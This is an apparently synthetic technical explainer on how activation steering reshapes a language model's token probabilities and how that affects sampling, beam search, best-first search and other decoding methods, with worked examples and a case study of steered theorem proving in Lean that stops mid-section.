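# How activation steering affects search and sampling that rely on a language model's probabilities

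## How search uses a model's probabilities, and where steering enters

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Activation steering changes those probabilities by altering the model's internal state while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers use it to push a model's output towards a topic, a sentiment or a way of reasoning. Decoding then turns the probabilities into text, either by drawing from them at random or by searching, which means building several candidate texts, comparing them and discarding most.

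Many search procedures compare candidates by the model's own probabilities. Steering changes those probabilities, so it can change both which candidates the model produces and how the search ranks them. How much each effect matters depends on the procedure.

### From logits to a score for a whole text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary between ten thousand and a hundred thousand. At each step the network computes one raw score per token, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

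p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(w) is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising a single logit lowers the probability of every other token, because the probabilities must sum to one.

A toy vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show this. Let "hot", "mild" and "cold" have logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them about 67%, 24% and 9%. Now suppose that an intervention raises the logit of "cold" from 0 to 1.5 and leaves the other two alone. The probabilities become about 51%, 19% and 31%. "Mild" has lost a quarter of its probability although its logit never moved. (A real intervention shifts all the logits at once, by amounts that depend on its strength.)

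The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, and for ten tokens at 0.45 each it is about 1 in 2,900. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, and the sum is called the sequence log-probability. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable text.

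This total favors short texts, since each further token can only lower it. For example, the natural logarithms of the probabilities sum to −2.8 for four tokens with probability 0.5 each, and to −5.1 for ten tokens with probability 0.6 each. The short text scores higher even though each token in the long one was more probable. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, reports that when Stahlberg and Byrne computed the single most probable output of machine translation models exactly, it was often the empty string.

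Length normalisation is the usual remedy. Its simplest form divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives −0.69 and −0.51 in the example and reverses the ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a more general version that divides by the length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1, where 1 gives the plain average. Normalisation is still a rule of thumb. Averaging can favour a text padded with predictable tokens, and Welleck and colleagues note that normalisation does not fully fix the problem in very wide searches.

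Neither version of the score measures truth, because a high probability means only that a text is typical of the language, as Aboulalaâ stresses.

### Changing the model's internal state

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. This running state is called the residual stream, a term that *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model computes the logits by taking the inner product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary.

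An activation intervention is any change to these internal vectors during a run, with the weights left as they are. The simplest kind adds a fixed vector at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the internal state at that layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. The later layers then process h′ instead of h, so the model produces different logits.

Turner and colleagues build v from a pair of prompts. They run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the internal state at the chosen layer each time, and subtract one from the other. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Other researchers average over many examples instead of using one pair. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes the mean internal state for one group of prompts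 minus the mean for another, scales the difference to length one, and adds α times the result at layer 40 for every token position.

The term "steering vector" now commonly means a direction that represents a concept. It originally meant only a vector that makes an unmodified network reproduce one particular sentence exactly, as Subramani (2026) defines it in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, a retrospective on the work that introduced the term.

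*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the same steering vector changes the output probabilities differently depending on the state it is added to and on what the later layers do with the sum. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), many studies report that results are very sensitive to the steering strength, and that a single strength for all inputs often works poorly. Steering does not in general act like a constant bonus for certain words, so a search method cannot remove its influence from a score by subtracting a fixed correction per word. It has to run the original model on a text to find the probability that model would have assigned.

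The other common intervention is ablation, which takes something out. For a direction d of length one, directional ablation computes

h′ = h − (d·h)d

and so deletes whatever part of the internal state points along d. *Angular Steering* (2025) sets the two operations side by side: addition needs careful tuning of its coefficient, while ablation removes the feature entirely. Its size follows from the state itself. Where h has no component along d nothing happens, and where the component is large the change is large. *SteeringSafety* (2025) also describes a milder variant that resets the component to an average baseline value instead of to zero. Switching off single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions, counts as an activation intervention too.

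### What each decoding method does with the probabilities

How much steering can affect a method depends on whether the method uses the model's probabilities, and on whether a bad score removes a candidate permanently or only makes it appear less often.

Plain sampling draws each token at random with the probability the model assigns to it, appends it to the text and repeats. In the toy example, the original model produces "cold" in 9% of draws and the steered model in 31%. The method never compares two texts, and it can draw any token. Aboulalaâ calls it the only rule whose outputs follow the model's distribution over whole texts exactly, and so the right choice for studying the model itself. Its practical weakness is that it sometimes draws implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and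 the model conditions all later tokens on it.

Truncation is the standard way to address that. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rescale the remaining probabilities and draw from them. A token that is cut has no chance of being drawn at that step, though it may be kept at the next. Steering can move tokens across the cutoff in either direction, even when it changes only one logit, as in the toy model. With k = 2, the original model keeps "hot" and "mild" and the steered one keeps "hot" and "cold", so "mild" drops from about one draw in four to none. With p = 0.9, the original model keeps only "hot" and "mild", which together hold 91%, but the steered model needs all three tokens to reach 90%, so "cold" becomes possible. Aboulalaâ describes top-p as the default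 in deployed conversational systems, and an experiment that keeps such a setting measures the combined effect of steering and truncation.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, however small its lead. In the toy example, it outputs "hot" both before and after steering, even though steering more than triples the probability of "cold". Something similar happens in one of Subramani's examples, which adds a vector from negative to positive sentiment while a small GPT-2 model reproduces "the desserts were very bland." At strengths 0.5 and 1.0 the sentence is unchanged, and at 1.5 the desserts are "very tasty". We can't tell from the output alone whether the probabilities rose gradually or jumped. Greedy decoding is still useful for experiments because it involves no randomness. *From Behavior to Mechanism* relies on this to attribute any difference between two outputs to α alone,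 with a run at α = 0 as the control.

Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text, so beam search keeps several partial texts at once. It extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, computes the sequence log-probability of each extension, and keeps the K best. Suppose that in the original toy model the best continuation of "hot" has probability 0.3, while "mild" has a continuation with probability 0.9. The complete texts then have probabilities of about 0.20 and 0.22. Greedy decoding chooses "hot" and ends with the less probable text, while a beam of two keeps both openings and finds the more probable one.

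Dropping a partial text is called pruning, and it is final. Beam search stores nothing from which it could revive the text, however good the continuation would have been. After the steering change, "mild" ranks third at the first step, and the same beam of two discards it before considering the second token. Beams are narrow in practice, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two to five partial texts as usually sufficient. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026 because the most probable text tends to be bland and repetitive. Beam search suits tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. It is also used on units larger than tokens, as in the searches Welleck and colleagues describe, which keep or drop whole steps of a mathematical argument.

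Best-first search is less likely, in principle, to lose a good partial solution. As *Lean-STaR* (2024) describes, it keeps every partial solution that it has not yet extended and always extends the one with the best score so far. With language models, it is mainly used for theorem proving, where the model proposes tactics, which are single proof steps in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks them. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) uses a typical set-up: 32 tactics for each state, a queue ordered by cumulative log-probability, and a budget of 50 or 600 expansions. A state with a poor score stays in the queue and may be extended later, but if the budget runs out first, the effect is the same as pruning. The cumulative score also falls with every step, which puts long partial proofs at a disadvantage to shorter ones.

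*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Monte Carlo tree search picks the next branch by adding an estimate of its reward to a bonus that grows when the search has neglected that branch. The search therefore visits a branch with a low estimate less often but doesn't rule it out. The reward often comes from outside the model. Some versions also favour branches to which the language model assigns high probability, and steering can affect these searches by changing those probabilities.

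In best-of-n, the model produces n complete answers, and a scorer picks one and discards the rest. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) lists unit tests and proof checkers for tasks that have them, and reward models for tasks that don't. A reward model is a separate network trained to predict how good an answer is. The sequence log-probability can also serve as the score. Best-of-n compares answers only once they are complete, so it doesn't drop one because of a weak opening, as beam search might.

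Majority vote samples many answers, usually each with its own chain of reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. It doesn't use the model's probabilities directly when choosing, but they determine how often each answer appears. Welleck and colleagues cite a proof that, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer with the largest total probability, summed over all the chains of reasoning that lead to it. An answer can therefore win even if each chain leading to it is improbable, as long as there are enough of them. Rare answers lose, but majority vote doesn't discard any samples before counting them. Weighted voting multiplies each vote by a score. If that score is the model's own confidence, the model's probabilities affect both how often an answer appears and how much each vote counts.

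### Sampler and scorer

In all these procedures, a sampler produces candidates and a scorer ranks them, even when one network does both. Welleck and colleagues call the two parts a generator g and a scoring function v, and treat each as replaceable. The distinction is easy to miss in ordinary beam search, because a single pass through the network supplies both the possible next tokens and their scores. Steering changes both sampling and scoring unless someone takes care to separate them.

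| Candidates come from | Ranking comes from | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model | Steered model | What comes out when a search relies on the edited probabilities throughout? | Beam search with the intervention always on |
| Steered model | Original model | Which steered candidates are also probable for the original model? | Rescoring finished answers with the intervention off |
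| Steered model | External scorer | Does steering put better candidates into the pool? | Best-of-n with a reward model or proof checker |
| Original model or human writers | Steered model | How does steering change the rating of text that it did not produce? | The perplexity test of Turner and colleagues |

The first combination is the default and the hardest to interpret. If steering lowers the success rate of a beam search, the candidates may have got worse, or good candidates may have been ranked too low. The final success rate alone doesn't show which happened. Comparing all four pairings of the original and steered models can distinguish the two explanations, because it shows the effect of changing only the model that proposes candidates or only the model that ranks them.

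Rescoring a complete text with the original model takes little compute. With steering switched off, a single pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the probability of each token. The log-probabilities that a steered run returns come from the steered model, so an experimenter who saves them for later ranking is using the method in the first row of the table, perhaps unintentionally. Keeping steering out of the scores takes more compute in beam search, because the original model has to score the partial texts at every step, before pruning.

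When an external scorer ranks the candidates, the model's probabilities don't affect the ranking. With a proof checker or a set of unit tests, a given answer passes or fails no matter which model wrote it. Reward models are less reliable. Welleck and colleagues warn that a learned scorer can misjudge texts unlike its training data, and that taking the best of very many candidates tends to select for those errors. Strongly steered text may well be unlike the training data, so a higher reward after steering is weaker evidence of better answers than a higher rate of passed tests.

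Some systems prompt the language model to judge its own candidates. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this self-evaluation from dedicated evaluators. These systems don't need to read log-probabilities, but the model scoring the candidates is still steered if the intervention stays on during judging.

Turner and colleagues used the approach in the last row of the table to check that their wedding vector did what they intended. They took sentences from web documents, half of them from documents with wedding-related words, and measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without the vector. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is length-normalised, and lower values mean better prediction. Steering improved the prediction of wedding-related sentences and left the rest about as good as before.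 Because the test used no text generated with steering, it shows the effect on ranking by itself. In a search over those same sentences, the steered model would rank the wedding sentences higher than the unsteered model would.

A scorer can also combine log-probability with other signals. *LeanProgress* (2025) orders a best-first proof search by log-probability together with a separate network's estimate of how many steps remain, and compares this with log-probability alone, using the same tactic generator. In steered proof search, where steering helped sampling more than best-first search, the steered model proposes the tactics and, if the log-probabilities in the queue come from the same run, also determines which states the search extends first. Steering doesn't affect Lean's check of the finished proof, so an invalid proof cannot pass, but the budget may run out while a valid one is still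 in the queue, a few steps from completion.

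## How token probabilities change as steering gets stronger

How much a steering vector changes a token's probability usually depends on how later layers process it. Adding the vector to the final hidden state, just before the model computes the logits, leaves no later layers to account for. If we also ignore the normalisation step that most models apply at that point, a short calculation gives the effect of any steering strength.

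### An edit just before the output layer

With o(w) as the stored output vector of token w, the logit is z(w) = h·o(w). Replacing the final vector h with h + αv gives

z′(w) = (h + αv)·o(w) = z(w) + α s(w), where s(w) = v·o(w)

The number s(w) is the token's alignment with the steering vector. After softmax, adding α s(w) to a logit multiplies the token's probability by exp(α s(w)), up to a common rescaling:

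p_α(w) = p(w) exp(α s(w)) / Z(α), with Z(α) = Σ p(u) exp(α s(u))

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Z(α) is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [p_α(a) / p_α(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + α (s(a) − s(b))

The left side is the log-odds of a against b, and it moves along a straight line as α grows. The probabilities themselves don't. Differentiating p_α(w) gives

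dp_α(w)/dα = p_α(w) (s(w) − s̄(α))

where s̄(α) is the average alignment of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token therefore gains only while its alignment exceeds the current average. That average keeps rising, because steering moves probability towards the aligned tokens, and it eventually passes every token except the best aligned.

Suppose a model must choose between "meeting", "party" and "wedding", with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Their alignments with a steering vector for weddings are 0, 1 and 2.

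| α | "meeting" (s = 0) | "party" (s = 1) | "wedding" (s = 2) | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 |

The probability of "party" peaks at about 40% when α is 1.32, where the average alignment reaches 1, and then falls even though steering is still raising its logit. Greedy decoding would output "meeting" up to α = 1.03, "party" from there to 1.61, and "wedding" beyond that. Smooth changes in probability thus produce two abrupt changes in the text. The same effect may fully explain why the desserts in Subramani's example suddenly changed from bland to tasty between strengths 1.0 and 1.5.

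### What a theory of steering strength predicts

The calculation takes the alignments as given, but *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out where they come from in a model simple enough for proofs. A concept is a set of tokens, the sets don't overlap, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more probable after a context of its own concept than after any other. The model has no layers and stores one vector per context, which it multiplies by an output matrix to reproduce the probabilities in its training data exactly. The steering vector is again a difference of means, here between contexts that show the target concept and contexts that don't.

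Steering this model produces exactly the exponential tilt above. A token's alignment is its average log-probability after the target contexts minus its average log-probability after the comparison contexts. So the vector favours a token to the extent that the model already gives it a higher probability when the concept is present.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove from this that almost every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, as it does for "party". They call this pattern a bump. Only the tokens with the very highest alignment keep getting more likely, and only those with the very lowest keep getting less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it, and some outside tokens peak below zero, so any positive steering makes them less likely. This leaves a range of strengths in which the model favours the target concept without narrowing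 its choice to a few words. The position of each peak depends on the context, which suggests that one strength won't suit all prompts.

The total probability of the target concept behaves more simply than that of its individual tokens. It rises throughout, along an S-shaped curve, while probability moves within the concept from moderately aligned words to the most aligned ones. Other concepts that contain no extreme tokens end up with nothing. (The paper's discussion has them returning to their unsteered value, but the limit it proves takes their probability to zero.)

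The third result concerns cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small α, steering raises it by

½ α² × (the variance of the alignments, averaged over contexts)

The formula has no term proportional to α, so a small push in either direction makes the model worse at predicting its training text. In the three-token example, the variance is 0.33, and the formula gives a loss increase of 0.16 at α = 1. The exact increase is 0.21, which multiplies perplexity by 1.2. Perplexity is multiplied by 2.6 at α = 2 and by 40 at α = 4, far more than the formula gives, because the quadratic approximation is accurate only when α is near zero.

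At very large strengths, the normalisation that we left out of the simple model changes the outcome. In a real transformer, the final step before the logits divides the vector by its length, up to a constant, and rescales each coordinate with learned weights. When α is huge, h + αv points almost exactly along v, and dividing by the length cancels α. The layers between the edit and the output also normalise their inputs, so their contributions stay bounded while αv grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, if the edit applies at every position, the logits approach those that the model would compute from the normalised v alone. The token probabilities therefore approach a fixed distribution that is the same for every prompt, and cross-entropy levels off, whereas in the simple model the best-aligned token would take all the probability. If a search ranked candidates by these probabilities,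 its scores would contain no information about the question.

### How well the predictions hold in real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using vectors for twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. In the main experiments they edited a middle layer. For each model they tracked eight tokens that were among the most probable at α = 200. Most of their probabilities rose and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. Because they chose tokens that were probable under strong steering, the plots confirm that this rise and fall occurs but don't show how common it is across the vocabulary.

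The tokens that dominated at α = 200 usually suited the concept, such as "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine or "laughter" and "ecstatic" for joy. They had the most extreme log-odds when the edit was at the final layer, but generally not when it was at an intermediate layer. So for mid-layer edits, the simple formula describes the shape of the curves better than it predicts which tokens will dominate.

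To measure how often a concept appeared in the output, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had another language model judge them. Most of the curves were S-shaped. In some of the others, punctuation became the most probable next token and the text became incoherent. For "evil" in the smallest Gemma 3 model, the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the early rise. The results for cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, were more consistent, with every model showing a U-shape around zero and a plateau at large strengths.

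*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether log-odds change linearly with steering strength. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements expressing personas such as psychopathy or moral nihilism, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They varied the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt that fitted the persona, up to 128. They modelled the log-odds of a persona-consistent answer as the sum of a constant, a term proportional to steering strength, and a term that grows with the number of examples. They fitted this formula to some steering strengths and tested it on others, where its predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average.

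The relationship held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the datasets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two, but not outside those ranges. It describes averages over many prompts, so a single prompt may deviate from it. In some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Within these limits, an edit several layers before the output shifted the choice between two answers much as an edit at the output would have.

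If the log-odds do move in a straight line, token b overtakes token a when α exceeds log [p(a)/p(b)] divided by s(b) − s(a). A model that is very sure of a needs a large α, and its text may break down before α gets that high. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports an informal experiment consistent with this. The author asked Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while adding a vector built from "owl" minus "hawk". Smaller models began to answer "owl", but the largest ones became incoherent first. The author guesses that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits, which would also weaken the vector's effect. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it used only a handful of questions and measured damage with five short coding tasks.

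### The cost in perplexity and repetition

Steering that takes probability away from ordinary text raises the model's perplexity on that text. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports perplexity on Wikipedia articles when vectors meant to suppress deception were added at layers 19 to 32. With a vector derived from the last token of prompts, perplexity was 5.2 at strength 0.5, 7.3 at 1 and 13.9 at 1.5. With a vector derived from response tokens, it was 8, 48 and 276 at the same strengths. The second vector also steered less effectively, so a large rise in perplexity doesn't indicate a strong steering effect. Random vectors left perplexity near its unsteered value.

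For the prompt vector, log-perplexity rose by 0.33 over the first step in strength and by 0.64 over the second, an upward curve like that of the quadratic rule. For the response vector, it rose by 1.80 and then 1.75, almost a straight line. The simple formula also becomes straight once the best-aligned tokens dominate, but the steering edited fourteen layers, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

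The effect on perplexity also depends on the text. When Turner and colleagues steered a model toward weddings, perplexity fell by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and by 0.6% on unrelated ones. This is consistent with the theorem that small amounts of steering always make predictions worse, because the theorem averages over text that the model already predicts as well as possible. On a selection of text with more aligned words than the model expects, the term proportional to α doesn't vanish, and perplexity falls at first as α increases. When Turner and colleagues put the word "weddings" before each sentence instead of steering, perplexity fell about as much on wedding sentences (11%) but rose by 13% on the others.

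The wedding vector raised the log-probability of "bride" by 1.62 on average, about a fivefold increase in probability, and that of "wedding" by 1.03. It lowered the log-probability of "Image" by 0.37 and that of "Apple" by 0.30. Among the largest gains were "OG" and "08", which have no obvious connection with weddings, so steering can unintentionally raise the probability of some tokens.

All these tests score text that the steered model didn't write. Another common method is to generate text with the steered model and compute its perplexity with a different model. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, using GPT-2 to compute perplexity. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B towards less toxic text, or towards fear or sadness. As they increased α, the intended effect grew and then levelled off. Perplexity stayed stable at low strengths and then climbed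 sharply, along with the share of repeated three- and four-word sequences. They chose strengths just below the point where perplexity began to climb sharply, which were 2 to 2.5 for Llama and 30 to 35 for Gemma. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the length of the steering vector.

Their main proposal is to steer each token only with some probability. On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, but keeping three quarters of the effect on the emotion tasks required steering about 70% of tokens. They report the fluency measurements on Gemma, where perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of steered tokens.

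Eshraghi and colleagues also used three safeguards in all their experiments. One is norm preservation, which rescales the edited vector to the length of the original:

h″ = h′ × |h| / |h′|

Norm preservation makes the edit change the direction of the internal state but not its size. Another safeguard keeps the state's component along the steering vector v within a fixed range, and a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens already used. In a test on Gemma, switching on all three together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to roughly a third. This result doesn't show what norm preservation contributes on its own, and a repetition penalty reduces repetition by design.

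Other evidence suggests that norm preservation contributes little by itself. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared six steering methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and found that plain addition and addition followed by rescaling behaved very similarly. If the edit comes immediately before the final normalisation, the two must give identical logits, because normalisation removes the difference in length. For edits at earlier layers, length still matters, because later layers add their outputs to the vector, and those outputs change the direction of a longer vector less.

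Keeping the norm of an internal state h exactly fixed during steering can increase perplexity. Suppose h has length 10, and the edit adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum has length 14.1, and shrinking it back to 10 reduces the component along the original h to 7.1. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated internal states strongly towards a concept, letting the states grow to 1.2 times their original length reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, compared with keeping the length fixed. The measured effect on sentiment, toxicity or truthfulness changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for everything else the state has to represent, although they didn't test that explanation directly.

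Perplexity also misses some failures. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a tenfold increase in steering strength raised the perplexity of GPT-2's output from 30 to 52. Strongly steered Qwen2.5 switched to Chinese, and its perplexity exceeded 2,400. But Gemma-3 produced useless strings like "contentment contentment", which had low perplexity because an outside model rated them as highly predictable. A repetition count detects this failure, so it makes sense to report both measures.

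Careful tuning can limit how much steering raises perplexity. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs, searching strengths up to 50 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 800 for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. The best settings caused only a minor rise in perplexity in 8 of 14 cases on Llama and 11 of 14 on Qwen.

### From single tokens to the ranking of whole texts

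Because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, the changes due to steering add up as well. In the simple case,

log p_α(text) = log p(text) + Σ [α s(w) − log Z(α)]

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text and Z has a different value at each position. Call the sum Δ, the accumulated change. Suppose text A originally scores higher than text B. Steering reverses their order when

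Δ(B) − Δ(A) > log p(A) − log p(B)

that is, when the difference between the accumulated changes exceeds the original gap. This condition holds for an edit at any layer, provided that we measure Δ instead of deriving it from alignments, by scoring each text once with steering and once without. A change that is the same for both texts cancels out. A vector can therefore raise perplexity a great deal without reordering candidates, or barely affect it on average and still reorder them.

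The wedding vector belongs to the second kind. Its perplexity ratios correspond to an average gain in log-probability of 0.134 per token on wedding-related sentences and 0.006 on the rest. Over 20 tokens, the difference adds up to 2.55, so a typical wedding sentence of that length would overtake an unrelated sentence to which the original model assigned up to 13 times the probability. Over 100 tokens, it would overcome a ratio of more than 300,000 to 1. Individual sentences will differ from these averages, but they show that a small effect per token can decide the ranking of long texts.

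This bias depends on the words in a text, not on its quality. In the simple case, the word "wedding" raises the score of "there was no wedding" as much as that of a sentence that describes one, if the model's predictions at that point were the same. Aligned words also gain most where the original model didn't expect them, so steering may raise the scores of topic words most where they fit worst. After "the bride and", the word "groom" already has a high probability and can't rise much further, but in a sentence about tax law its probability can rise much more.

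Steering changes the total score of a longer text more, because each token adds its own change. Whether the score rises or falls on average depends on which model the text was sampled from. In the three-token example at α = 1, if every position is the same choice, text sampled from the original model loses an average of 0.21 per token when the steered model scores it. That is a loss of 2.1 for 10 tokens and 6.3 for 30. Text sampled from the steered model gains an average of 0.25 per token over its original score, so longer texts gain more.

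The scores a steered model gives its own text are even harder to compare across strengths. In the same example, the average log-probability per token of a model's own samples is −0.75 without steering, −1.06 at α = 1, −0.98 at α = 2 and −0.31 at α = 4. The most strongly steered model gives its own output the best scores because little uncertainty remains about each next word. Gemma-3's repeated "contentment" is an extreme case of this. Calibration describes whether such scores still indicate how often an answer is right.

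Length normalisation stops the bias towards the topic from growing with sentence length but doesn't remove it. Wedding sentences still gain 0.128 per token over others, so a wedding sentence overtakes any unrelated one whose average score was higher by less than that. For instance, a wedding sentence at −2.60 per token would overtake an unrelated one at −2.50.

If an experimenter steers only a random share of the tokens, as Eshraghi and colleagues do, the same text gets a different score whenever the random draws differ. Two candidates may then change rank by chance unless the experimenter fixes the draws for each position. The experiments in *A Coin Flip Per Token* used a single decoding configuration and didn't include beam search.

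How these biases affect a search depends on which texts it compares. Standard beam search mostly compares partial texts with the same number of tokens, so the words they contain matter more than their length. A candidate whose aligned words come late may drop out before those words raise its score. Best-first search compares partial solutions of different lengths. If it ranks them by total log-probability from a steered model, a change of a few tenths per token can alter how far it follows one line of reasoning before switching to another.

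## Proof search in Lean, where steering helped sampling more than best-first search

The most direct evidence about steering and search comes from theorem proving. In *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving*, Shashank Kirtania and Arun Iyer tested steered models on the same theorems with best-first search, which ranks partial proofs by the model's probabilities, and with sampling, which does not rank them. In versions 1 and 4 of the paper, steered sampling proved more theorems than steered search in every comparison, and steering either barely changed the number of theorems search proved or reduced it.

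### How a language model searches for a proof

A proof in Lean starts from a state, which lists the assumptions we may use and the goals we still have to prove. Each tactic is a step that changes the state. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, describe Lean as a function that takes a state and a tactic and returns either a new state or an error. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

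*Lean-STaR* gives a small example proof that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. The first tactic starts an induction on k, which leaves two goals, one for k = 0 and one for the step from k to k + 1. The assumption n ≤ m proves the first goal. For the second, a rewriting tactic removes the extra 1 from both sides, and the induction hypothesis proves what remains.

In best-first search, every tactic that Lean accepts adds a new state to the queue. *LeanProgress* gives the usual rule for scoring these states:

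score(state) = Σ (average log-probability per token of each tactic that led to the state)

A long tactic therefore suffers no penalty for its length, although a long proof does.

*Lean-STaR* and versions 1 and 4 of Kirtania and Iyer's paper put a minus sign in front of the log-probability in this rule but still select the state with the largest sum. A search that followed the rule literally would always extend the least probable partial proof. The minus sign is almost certainly a mistake in the write-up, since *Lean-STaR* calls its rule standard practice and the standard rule has no minus sign. The literal rule would reverse the explanation of the results, because improbable text would move a tactic up the queue.

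Sampling is simpler. The model draws one tactic, Lean applies it, and the model draws the next one for the resulting state. If Lean rejects a tactic, the model draws again. The program makes many attempts, each starting from the original theorem, and the theorem counts as proved if any attempt succeeds. According to *Lean-STaR*, 32 attempts with up to 50 tactics each take about as much computing time as one search that expands 50 states with 32 tactics each.

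### The steering vector and the pass rates

Kirtania and Iyer claimed that language models often find the right tactic but rank it badly among the candidates. They hoped to correct this by steering the model towards informal mathematical reasoning. They computed the steering vector from the difference between the model's internal states on prompts with and without natural-language explanations alongside the formal material. They then added the vector to the residual stream while the model wrote its proofs.

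The steered model explains its steps in comments, which Lean ignores. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to show that y² − x² = 1, given that two functions agree at both x and y and that x² < y². The steered model factors a fourth-degree polynomial for each variable and works through the possible values of x² and y². Before nearly every step, it writes a comment in English saying what it will do, and some comments are longer than the command that follows.

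The benchmark was miniF2F, whose test set has 244 competition and textbook problems that people translated into Lean. The models were Llemma-7B and InternLM2-7B, both trained for mathematics, and the stronger InternLM2.5-StepProver, trained specifically to prove theorems step by step. K is the number of separate attempts at each theorem. The numbers in brackets are the percentages converted to counts of theorems, rounded to the nearest whole number.

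| Model | Search, original model | Search, steered model | Sampling, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 26.2% (64) | 26.3% (64) | 28.1% (69) |
| InternLM2-7B | 30.3% (74) | 26.8% (65) | 32.4% (79) |
| StepProver, K = 2 | 50.7% (124) | 49.18% (120) | 52.4% (128) |
| StepProver, K = 256 | 65.9% (161) | 65.57% (160) | 66.39% (162) |

Steering left Llemma-7B's best-first search result unchanged and lowered the other three. Version 4 describes StepProver's drop as the only exception, although InternLM2-7B lost more than twice as many percentage points.

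The table has no column for the original model under sampling, because versions 1 and 4 don't report that result for these models. We therefore can't tell how much of the advantage in the last column comes from steering and how much from sampling. For InternLM2-7B, *Lean-STaR* reports the missing result as 28.7%, or 70 theorems. If the two set-ups are comparable, the steered model proved about nine more theorems than the original under sampling and about nine fewer under search.

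In the InternLM2-7B results, steering seems to have made a correct proof more likely to turn up in a random draw, but made the scores a worse guide to which partial proof to extend. This is not what we would expect from the starting claim. If the original model's main fault were poor ranking, and steering corrected it, best-first search should have gained at least as much as sampling, because it depends on ranking.

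As a control, Kirtania and Iyer also replaced their vector with random ones. Compared with the unsteered results in version 5 of the paper, the random vectors hurt search more than sampling. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to make a model write comments, so this suggests that search is more sensitive than sampling to disturbances in general. The evidence is weak because the comparison combines numbers from two versions of the paper that disagree on other points.

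### How a comment can sink a good tactic

Kirtania and Iyer attribute the poor search results to the natural-language comments the model writes along with its tactics. These comments make the average log-probability low and noisy, and best-first search relies on that average alone.

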